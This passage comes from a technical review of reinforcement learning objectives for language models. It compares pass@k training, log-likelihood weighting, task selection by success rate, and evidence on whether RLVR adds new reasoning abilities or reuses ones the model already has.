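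*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduces PKPO, which also averages over all possible subsets of k attempts within a larger group. It handles graded rewards too, for which it maximises the highest score among k attempts. A toy problem in the paper shows how this changes behaviour. The model picks a number, with some random scatter around its target, and the reward is the square of that number up to 1 and zero above 1. If only one attempt counts, the model should aim well short of 1, because an overshoot earns nothing. It should aim much closer to 1 when the best of many attempts counts, since a few overshoots do no harm as long as one attempt lands just below 1.

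### When a checker can pick the winner

The case for best-of-k training is strongest when the user will make k attempts and can tell which one worked. Zhang and colleagues compare two policies. One earns 6 every time. The other averages 5 per attempt, but the better of two attempts averages 7.5, as would happen if each attempt earned 0 or 10 with equal probability. Ordinary training rewards the first policy more, but someone who can keep the better of two attempts should choose the second.

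In programming, one correct attempt among many is often enough, because tests can identify it. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. On programming-contest problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. For a user who can run 128 programs through the tests, this training made the model slightly worse. With an all-or-nothing reward, both measures fell by more than half, so the form of the reward mattered more here than the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@128. Formal mathematics is similar, since one valid proof is enough and a proof checker can identify it, however many attempts failed first.

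Walder and Karkhanis measured the gains and losses from PKPO. They trained two models for either pass@1 or pass@8, then tested them on problems not used in training. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Pass@1 after pass@1 training | Pass@1 after pass@8 training | Pass@16 after pass@1 training | Pass@16 after pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
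| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. The standard errors are below one point, and the gains are many times larger than these errors, but the smallest loss is only about twice the uncertainty in the difference.

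On ARC-AGI-1, however, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, training for pass@8 greatly improved pass@1 as well. Ordinary training had stalled. Over the whole run, Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% when it trained for pass@8. When nearly every attempt fails, the model first has to find and retain some successes, and training for the best of several attempts helps with that. Rewarding rare successes can therefore be the quickest way to improve typical performance too, at least at the start of training.

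The ordinary training in these experiments subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so its weight was 1, as in REINFORCE. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much PKPO would gain over GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues used RSPO to train the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, then tested it on five sets of math problems. Again, each version tended to do best on the pass@k that matched its training. The models trained with larger k also kept more variety in their outputs. The pattern held for a 7-billion-parameter model and for two newer sets of problems that could not have been in its pretraining data.

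More recent work has mostly made these methods less noisy. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) noticed in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that PKPO's advantages are never negative, so it can reinforce a rollout but never penalize one. Their method, MaxPO, subtracts a baseline so that each group's advantages sum to zero. This cut the variance of the updates by 77% on Llama-3.2-3B and improved pass@256, averaged over five mathematics tests, by 2.4%. The improvement was 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. MaxPO also outperformed GRPO.

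### The cost to single answers

On any single task, pass@k rises whenever p rises, and the weight k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ is never negative. Pass@k training may give an easy task little weight, but it never pushes the model to do worse on that task, so it is not obvious why best-of-k training should lower pass@1.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to one task's effect on another. All tasks share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one can harm another. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time on a hard task and 90% of the time on an easy one, and an update would raise the first rate by 1 percentage point and lower the second by 2. Training for pass@1 would reject this update because the average success rate falls. Training for pass@8 gives the hard task a weight of 5.6 and the easy one a weight of less than one in a million.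 It would favor the update, which raises pass@8 on the hard task by more than 5 percentage points and leaves pass@8 on the easy task practically unchanged.

Barakat and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps each. On 500 unseen problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.4%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They also measured the angle between the updates that would best improve pass@8 and pass@1. The two updates were almost at right angles at the start (cosine +0.03) and partly opposed by the end (cosine −0.25). The conflict appeared early and pass@1 kept falling while it lasted, which fits the explanation well.

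In the same work, measurements on two larger models also showed that hard tasks conflicted with the average. But these measurements compared only very hard tasks with very easy ones, which makes the conflict look sharper than it would be in an ordinary training set.

For a product that shows each user one answer, losing two or three points of pass@1 to gain pass@8 is not worthwhile. One remedy is to change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k at every larger k they measured. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that the benefits of training for pass@k can carry over to pass@1.

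### Log-likelihood as a compromise

Tajwar and colleagues propose a weight between those of GRPO and pass@k. Their method, MaxRL, applies pretraining's penalty of −log p to the probability of a correct rollout, which gives a weight of 1/p. This can be written as a series:

1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + …

The first term is the weight for pass@1, the second is half the weight for pass@2, the third is a third of the weight for pass@3, and so on. Maximising log p therefore means maximising pass@k for all k together, with less emphasis on larger k. REINFORCE uses only the first term.

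In practice, MaxRL differs from GRPO only in dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A single success in 16 rollouts then gets an advantage of +15, compared with +3.87 under GRPO, while each of eight successes gets +1 under both. Tajwar and colleagues prove that N rollouts give exactly the first N − 1 terms of the series in this version of the method. More rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

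In the first test of MaxRL, a model of about 3 million parameters trained on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat a REINFORCE-style method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. In another test, a model of 360 million parameters trained on the same school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and the REINFORCE-style method reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and then their pass@k fell a lot. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook both at around 30 passes and was still improving at the end.

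The most relevant test used two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four test sets, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It also had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight comparisons. With a perfect checker, a user would have needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples from the GRPO model to match the MaxRL one.

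MaxRL seems to avoid the trade-off that PKPO makes, probably because it favours hard tasks while still giving easier ones substantial weight. Under log-likelihood, a task with a success rate of 1/2 has 1/8 of the weight of a task with a success rate of 1/16. Under pass@16, it has only about 1/12,400 of the weight. GRPO's weight rises again as the success rate approaches 1, and Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to the loss of pass@k when a training set contains many easy tasks.

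These models are small by current standards, and not everyone has found a benefit. *ANCORA* (2026), a system that writes its own training problems, divides by the mean as MaxRL does. Its early runs showed no large or consistent difference from GRPO's version, though they were not a controlled comparison. *RL2ML* (2026) argues that even if MaxRL approaches log-likelihood as the number of rollouts grows, log-likelihood may not be the best objective for a training run of limited length. It describes a range of weights from REINFORCE, through log-likelihood, to weights that emphasize rare successes even more. Heavier weights also amplify lucky guesses that the checker accepts.

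### Do all the objectives lead to the same place?

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. Every h in the table increases with p, so every objective is at its maximum when the model solves every task every time. If the training set has only one question, maximizing any of them is the same problem. They compare the debate to an old one about two popular ways of scoring classifier errors, which usually give comparable results once there is enough data. They see no reason to prefer any h to plain p and say the best choice will depend on the context. They also question the use of maximum likelihood to justify log p, because log p has its usual statistical meaning only if the task has a single correct response.

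The argument is correct about the ideal end point, but the time a model takes to get there may vary greatly between methods. If training directly adjusts the log-odds of success on a single task, with unlimited rollouts and the same step size for each method, going from a success rate of 0.1% to 50% takes about 1,000 units of training with REINFORCE, 63 with GRPO and 8 with log-likelihood. With 16 rollouts the differences are smaller, because the weight on a success can't exceed 3.87 for GRPO or 15 for MaxRL. They are still large enough to determine whether a model learns a hard task before the developers run out of time and money. The stalled training on ARC-AGI-1 looks like a real example of this problem.

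The model may also be unable to reach the shared optimum. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to be perfect on every task at once, but in experiments by Barakat and colleagues, improving on some tasks worsened performance on others. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions, chiefly that each of the model's strategies can solve some tasks that none of its other strategies can.

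Sometimes the model simply can't tell which answer is right. *Beyond Sharpening* gives an example with three possible answers, whose chances of being correct are 62.5%, 12.5% and 25% as far as the model can tell. The best policy then depends on the objective:

| Objective | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 or GRPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MaxRL with 8 rollouts | 73% | 1% | 26% |
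| Pass@4 | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| Log-likelihood | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

A model trained for pass@1 should always give the most likely answer, which is right 62.5% of the time. Further attempts don't help because they are all the same. A model trained for pass@4 should vary its attempts. It finds the right answer within four attempts 85% of the time, but any single attempt is right only 42% of the time. In this example, the two objectives require different behavior even after perfect training, and improving the best of several outputs makes the typical output worse. Davis and Recht's argument holds for tasks the model can master completely, and the choice of objective matters most for other tasks.

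### Choosing tasks by success rate

Developers also decide which tasks go into training, and this can matter as much as the weight w(p). A task's effective weight is w(p) multiplied by how often they include it, so a task they leave out has an effective weight of zero.

For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training tasks what they look for in a task. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One person suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The 0% tasks become learnable as the model improves, and a developer might discard a task once its success rate reaches about 70%. These are informal interview remarks about what some practitioners want, so they don't establish what every laboratory does.

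Developers who follow this advice do train on tasks that the model usually fails, but their reasons are practical. GRPO gets no training signal from a task with no successes, and such a task may be impossible or have a faulty checker. Mistakes are also costly. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to make, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing on each one.

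The minimum success rate makes sense given the number of rollouts. On a task with a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is only 28% in a group of 16, 73% in a group of 64, and 92% in a group of 128. As a useful side effect, the upper limit of 70% removes most of the range in which GRPO would again give easier tasks more weight. GRPO's large-group weight falls from 7.1 at a success rate of 2% to a low of 2.0, then barely rises by 70%.

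Several published methods favor tasks the model solves about half the time, a higher success rate than these practitioners aim for. *DARE* (2026) samples most often near 50%, where rewards vary most. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) chooses questions by training a second model to predict √(p(1 − p)) for each one. That quantity is exactly GRPO's average push on the log-odds, so the method picks the tasks from which GRPO learns fastest at that moment. *ThinkPrior* counts how often a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure. This happens 99% of the time at a success rate of 50% and 34% of the time at 5% or 95%.

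The two kinds of advice may have different purposes. These methods choose what to train on next, whereas a laboratory that buys tasks wants them to stay useful as the model improves. A task that the model initially solves 5% of the time will pass through the informative middle range of success rates, but one that starts at 50% soon becomes too easy.

Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty has drawbacks as well. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math models, *CircuitLens* (2026) found that this could do worse than random choice on the hardest problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes that recent methods increasingly rely on estimates of difficulty to decide which tasks to repeat or prioritise, but these estimates are rough. For example, a developer who discarded every task with no success in 16 rollouts would lose about 44% of the tasks with a true success rate of 5%, including many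 that the model was ready to learn.

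## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or repeats existing ones more often

Training can raise a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 90% without adding any new ability, by making the model produce a solution it already found occasionally much more often. According to one influential view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly works this way. If so, it would help little on unfamiliar tasks, where the base model may have no correct solution to repeat.

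To test this, researchers need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The companies with the strongest models don't release the earlier versions, so the experiments below used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The mechanisms seen in these experiments may well operate in larger models too, but nobody has run the experiments at frontier scale, where training is longer and covers far more kinds of task.

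### Why a base model can win with enough attempts

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after training. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six test sets, ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Even a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead lost its lead as k increased.

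A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each of ten test problems 5% of the time. After training, the model solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%. But the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed 80%, while the base model's exceeds 80% at 32 attempts and reaches 99.9% at 128.

Pass@k on a single problem falls only if the model's success rate on that problem falls. So if the pass@k curves from before and after training cross, training made the model worse at some problems, and didn't merely fail to make new ones solvable. This fits the results on Minerva, where more problems had success rates near 100% after training, but more also had a rate of exactly zero. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

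Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing successes more frequent, and that the base model sets the limit on what it can solve. They offer two more pieces of evidence. On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that the trained model solved were among those the base model had solved. They also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

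perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

where p is the probability that the base model gives each token. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the most predictable of the base model's own.

The perplexity test covered only two problems. Perplexity also averages over many tokens, so a solution can have a low perplexity even if it contains a key step that the base model would almost never generate. In a 2,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.20, replacing an ordinary token with one to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity only to about 1.21.

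The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, and in every case pass@1 after training remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. Sampling more randomly from the trained model didn't let it solve the problems that only the base model could solve.

Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, did add abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. The small model therefore had the capacity to learn more, but it learned from the stronger model's solutions and not from its own attempts.

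### Counting the problems gained and lost

If a model learns to solve ten new problems but stops solving ten others, its average score stays the same. To detect such changes, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the starting and trained models question by question, with at least 1,024 attempts per question and usually several thousand in mathematics. A question counts as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

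| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these changes are luck. If a model solves a question about once in 5,000 attempts, it will solve it in some runs and not in others, even if the model stays the same. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses, or even 8 against 23. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the 16 gains against 23 losses could easily be chance.

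Most of the benefit came on questions that the model could solve both before and after training. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, which would look like a new ability to anyone who asks only once. With 2,048 attempts, however, both versions solved every instance.

The results also differed by domain. Of the 48 questions that ProRL v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. Gained questions made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics and 0.7% in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the earlier version of ProRL was still ahead of its starting model at the largest number of attempts shown. Its developers think that base models are hard to surpass mainly in fields that the models' earlier training covered well. If so, base models would be easier to surpass on unfamiliar tasks, which that training covered least. But outside mathematics, ProRL v2 still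 lost more questions (113) than it gained (39).

Gains can also disappear as training continues. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on a set of olympiad problems. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 problems it had not solved before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had. By the end, it had gained only 5 problems and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

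Another comparison trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, or supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, DAPO gave the better pass@1 (40.8%, against 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning). But DAPO lowered pass@256 from the base model's 63.2% to 55.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 66.9%. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

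### Correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support

Lucky answers can inflate pass@k in mathematics when k is large. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains the crossing curves. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the written reasoning.)

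One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a DAPO-trained version of the same model, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the solutions. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also show why training can favour good reasoning when the checker sees only the answer. Let c be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

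correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

Suppose 20% of rollouts contain correct reasoning, and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the others. The average advantage is then +0.97 for rollouts with correct reasoning and −0.24 for those with flawed reasoning. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though each rollout that reaches the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it still gets an advantage of +1.18.

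The theorem doesn't contradict the main claim of Yue and colleagues. If c is zero, the model has no correct reasoning to reinforce, so the theorem describes how good reasoning that already exists becomes more common. The experiment challenges the claim more strongly, but its result depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and base models often skip steps, so a strict judge would lower their scores even where their approach was right. Wen and colleagues did confirm the judge's reliability with manual checks.

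Yue and colleagues had also checked by hand whether the base model's correct answers were lucky. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 5 of 6 such problems on AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. They found the same crossing in programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident. Lucky answers therefore probably exaggerate the crossing in mathematics, but they can't account for all of it. The programming evidence is also mixed, since Wen and colleagues cite a trained model that kept its lead on recent programming problems at large K.

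### Rare methods in the pretraining data

Reinforcement learning can sometimes turn a model that guesses into one that is always right just by making it use an existing method more often. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with parity, where the input is a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Flipping the sign of any one number flips the answer, so a model that ignores even one of them can do no better than guess. The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the running product after each number.

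The researchers trained small models from scratch on a mixture in which 25% of the examples showed the running product and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the models wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and were right when they did. Otherwise they guessed, so they were right 62.5% of the time overall. When they always took the most probable next token, they gave short answers and were right only half the time, even after more than ten million examples.

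Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% within a few updates. The mechanism is simplest for a method that trains the model on its own correct outputs. All the long answers survive the check, but only half the short guesses do. If p is the share of long answers before a round of training, the share afterwards is

2p / (1 + p)

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73%. Once that share exceeds one third, the most probable output is also a long answer. If only 1% of the examples had shown the steps, six rounds would have been enough to pass one third.

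Parity also illustrates the complaint about pass@k. In its usual mode of answering, the pretrained model does no better than chance. Yet its pass@10 is 99.99%, mostly through guessing, so at k = 10 it seems to have nothing left to learn.

Training on parity did help with new inputs. There are about 10¹⁵ possible rows of 50 numbers, so almost none of the test rows had appeared in training. But the model had to get the method from pretraining. If the pretraining data lacks the method a task requires, reinforcement learning has no existing chance of success to double. The result also depends on enough pretraining, because reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it began too early.

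Experiments with multiplication and with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. In one, the 3-billion-parameter model first learned from school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included any reasoning. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched a model trained on the reasoning for every problem. It then improved further, producing solutions unlike those in the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on its original pretraining.

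### Planning as finding a path

As a model improves, its answers become more alike. Wu and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all the answers to a question agree and rises as they become more varied. ProRL's answer entropy on mathematics fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while its average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Its uncertainty about individual tokens rose slightly during the same training, so a developer who tracked only token uncertainty would have missed the drop in answer variety.

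For a question with one right answer, much of this narrowing is improvement. But a planning task often has many valid solutions, and a model that forgets most of them, which is called diversity collapse, has fewer alternatives if one plan fails. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of FLARE) explains how this can happen by treating planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, each node is an arrangement of the blocks, each link is a legal move, and a plan is a path from the starting arrangement to the goal. The main experiments used a random graph with 100 nodes. About 20% of the start-goal pairs were used for training, with ten example paths for each, and the rest were used for testing.

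Supervised fine-tuning on these paths teaches the model to reproduce how often each step appears in them. Suppose that, in the training paths towards a certain goal, the step after node X was A seven times and B three times. Wang and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. If no training path towards that goal went through X, the best-fitting model could predict any next step. The training doesn't teach the model to join a route from X to Y with a route from Y to the goal, even if both appear in other examples. This is a serious weakness on unfamiliar tasks, because many of them combine familiar pieces in new ways.

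Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO do better than supervised training on the original paths because the model makes its own attempts. When the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other, each update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the valid paths the model has just produced. Some of those paths are not in the original data, so the training set gradually grows. Accuracy on new pairs rose at first with policy gradient training, whereas further supervised training on the original paths lowered it.

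The number of different correct paths the model produced in 100 attempts then began to fall. Although the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, it eventually produced only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell.

Random drift can cause this loss even when every path earns the same reward. Suppose A and B are equally good and the model chooses each half the time. If it happens to choose A, the rewarded update raises A's probability, perhaps to 60%. After that, A gets frequent small increases and B gets rarer but larger ones. These balance on average, so the probabilities don't tend to return to even. Chance keeps shifting them until one option has nearly all the probability. The model then almost never chooses the other option, so that option is very unlikely to recover.

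A model trained with GRPO should not drift in this way once it reaches perfect accuracy, because groups of answers with identical scores produce no update. Before then, it can still stop producing some correct solutions.

One remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that any step the model keeps then ends up with a probability proportional to

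starting probability × e^(v / λ)

where v is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty. Two equally good steps keep their original ratio, which preserves variety. But the penalty also protects mistakes. With λ = 0.5, a useless step becomes only 7.4 times less likely relative to a certain one, compared with about 22,000 times for λ = 0.1. In the experiments, a stronger penalty indeed gave more varied paths and lower training accuracy.

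### Rewarding the intermediate steps

Q-learning, a method better known from game-playing programs, doesn't have to choose between variety and accuracy in this way. The model learns a value for each possible step:

value of a step = reward for the step + value of the best step after it

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of reward. When they rewarded only complete valid paths, the values for a given goal all drifted towards the same number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The second reward gave 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any move along a nonexistent link. The value of a step that doesn't itself reach the goal then settles at 1 if the step is legal and the goal is still reachable from there, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is.

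Every good step ends up with the same value, so the model doesn't come to favor one over the others. This version matched policy gradient on the training pairs and was much more accurate on new ones. It also worked when trained on paths that the model generated before reinforcement learning.

However, this reward needs a checker that can recognise an illegal move, which is easy for a task written in PDDL but hard for a business negotiation or a mathematical proof in ordinary English. It also gives a step the same value whether the goal is two moves away or twenty, so it does not encourage shorter plans.

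Wang and colleagues built a graph of Blocksworld's arrangements and the legal moves between them, then compared how well models learned it under each kind of training. Every legal move appeared at least once in the supervised examples, but the supervised model learned many of the rare ones poorly. Models trained with policy gradient or Q-learning learned the moves better.

These results come from a single-layer transformer, whereas large language models have dozens of layers. Each arrangement of blocks was a single token, so the model never had to read a description or keep track of individual blocks. The experiments make diversity collapse easy to understand, but they can't show how strong it is in a full-sized model.

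### Solutions that no rollout happens to show

A group of rollouts can teach a model only about the solutions it contains. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a task are correct, and that 5% of all its rollouts use an unusual but correct method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N rollouts leads to an update without including the unusual method:

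(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Here μ is the chance that a rollout is correct (0.5) and τ is the chance that it uses the rare method (0.05). The first term is the probability that no rollout uses the rare method, and the other two remove the groups that are all correct or all wrong. The result is 45% for groups of 2, 71% for groups of 4, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes, which many developers use, because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare method.

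If the samples used for an update don't include an unusual but correct method, the update makes the common solutions more likely. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the unusual method can become less likely even as the overall success rate rises.

F-GRPO reduces this effect by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct rollouts. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven successes out of eight gets a factor of 0.35, and a group with one success gets 0.94. (In the terms of the previous section, this changes GRPO's weight to 1/√p in large groups, so the weight no longer rises for tasks the model has nearly mastered.)

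Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, then tested it on mathematics and on three kinds of task outside that training: following detailed instructions, solving logic puzzles and answering graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 | Other tasks pass@1 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
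| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

The last two columns are the most direct evidence here about unfamiliar tasks. Training on mathematics nearly doubled pass@1 on other kinds of tasks, so some of what the model learned carried over. But all four trained versions solved fewer of those tasks within 256 attempts than the model did before training, and the version trained with groups of 8 dropped by almost 15 points.

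The mathematics columns show that the base model doesn't always overtake the trained model when both get more attempts. With groups of 2, the trained model did better at both 1 and 256 attempts. Penalising changes from the starting model raised GRPO's pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 72.0% with groups of 8. But Yue and colleagues had found that a weak penalty of this kind made pass@128 much worse, so its effect seems to depend on the details of the training.

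F-GRPO's weighting raised average pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, in mathematics and on the other tasks. The gains in mathematics ranged from 0.3 to 8.1 points.

Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes in which only one path counted as correct. The weighting raised final pass@256 there too, from 67–77%, depending on group size, to 76–97%. Because these mazes had no rare alternative solutions to lose, the model must have been losing its ability to solve some mazes as it improved on others. This resembles the interference between tasks in the previous section.

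### Planning, execution and the coverage wall

None of these comparisons shows which part of problem-solving improves. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divide problem-solving into planning (choosing the steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (noticing and fixing errors). They measured planning and execution in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, before and after GRPO training on competition mathematics.

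For each problem, GPT-4.1 mini listed the essential steps of the official solution. It then judged whether each of the tested model's 64 attempts included those steps and, if so, carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model usually had a valid plan, but execution was much weaker and depended heavily on model size. GRPO improved execution more than planning. It removed many elementary mistakes in arithmetic and logic but left errors in high-school mathematics largely unchanged.

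"Planning" here means only choosing the three or four steps these problems typically need, which is mostly a matter of recognising the type of problem. This is much easier than finding the right order of pushes in Sokoban, so the result that planning is easy for small models doesn't extend to such puzzles.

The largest gains came on problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved fairly often. On training problems that it initially solved about 40% of the time, its success rate rose by 45 percentage points. On unseen problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, on those it initially solved around 60% of the time. GRPO also made results less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

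Training enabled the model to solve only two of the problems it had never solved before in a sample of the training set, and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit the "coverage wall". The results don't establish a strict limit, because 64 failures don't rule out a success rate of 1%, and GRPO may have raised such low rates without producing a success in the sampled attempts.

The researchers then built an artificial task to test when training can get past the wall. A small model had to work out a hidden series of actions from a coded question and apply them to a starting state. During pretraining, irrelevant tokens hinted at the right actions, but these hints were unreliable afterwards. In this setting, GRPO again mostly improved execution and increased coverage slightly. Coverage increased more when the researchers removed the misleading hints, reduced the number of possible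 actions, or supplied four times as much reinforcement learning data.

The last of these is the most relevant to larger models, because developers can add more varied training tasks. It suggests that RLVR can teach a model to solve new problems if the model discovers a useful action on one problem and can apply it to others with the same structure. But the artificial task has few possible actions, so the model can discover them by trial and error much more easily than it could discover a new idea in mathematics.

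### Moving the boundary with a curriculum

Ordinary RLVR gets no signal from problems that the model always fails, which is exactly where a new ability would be most useful. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to bring such problems within reach. Each round of their method has three stages:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by difficulty.
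2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit. Some of these took the model more than 32 attempts, and it never solved the others. The model learns from these solutions by supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones, but also enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had risen by 9.8 percentage points on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five starting models had left a total of 538 test problems unsolved. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 that they had been able to solve before. Wu and colleagues found roughly the opposite balance of gains and losses.

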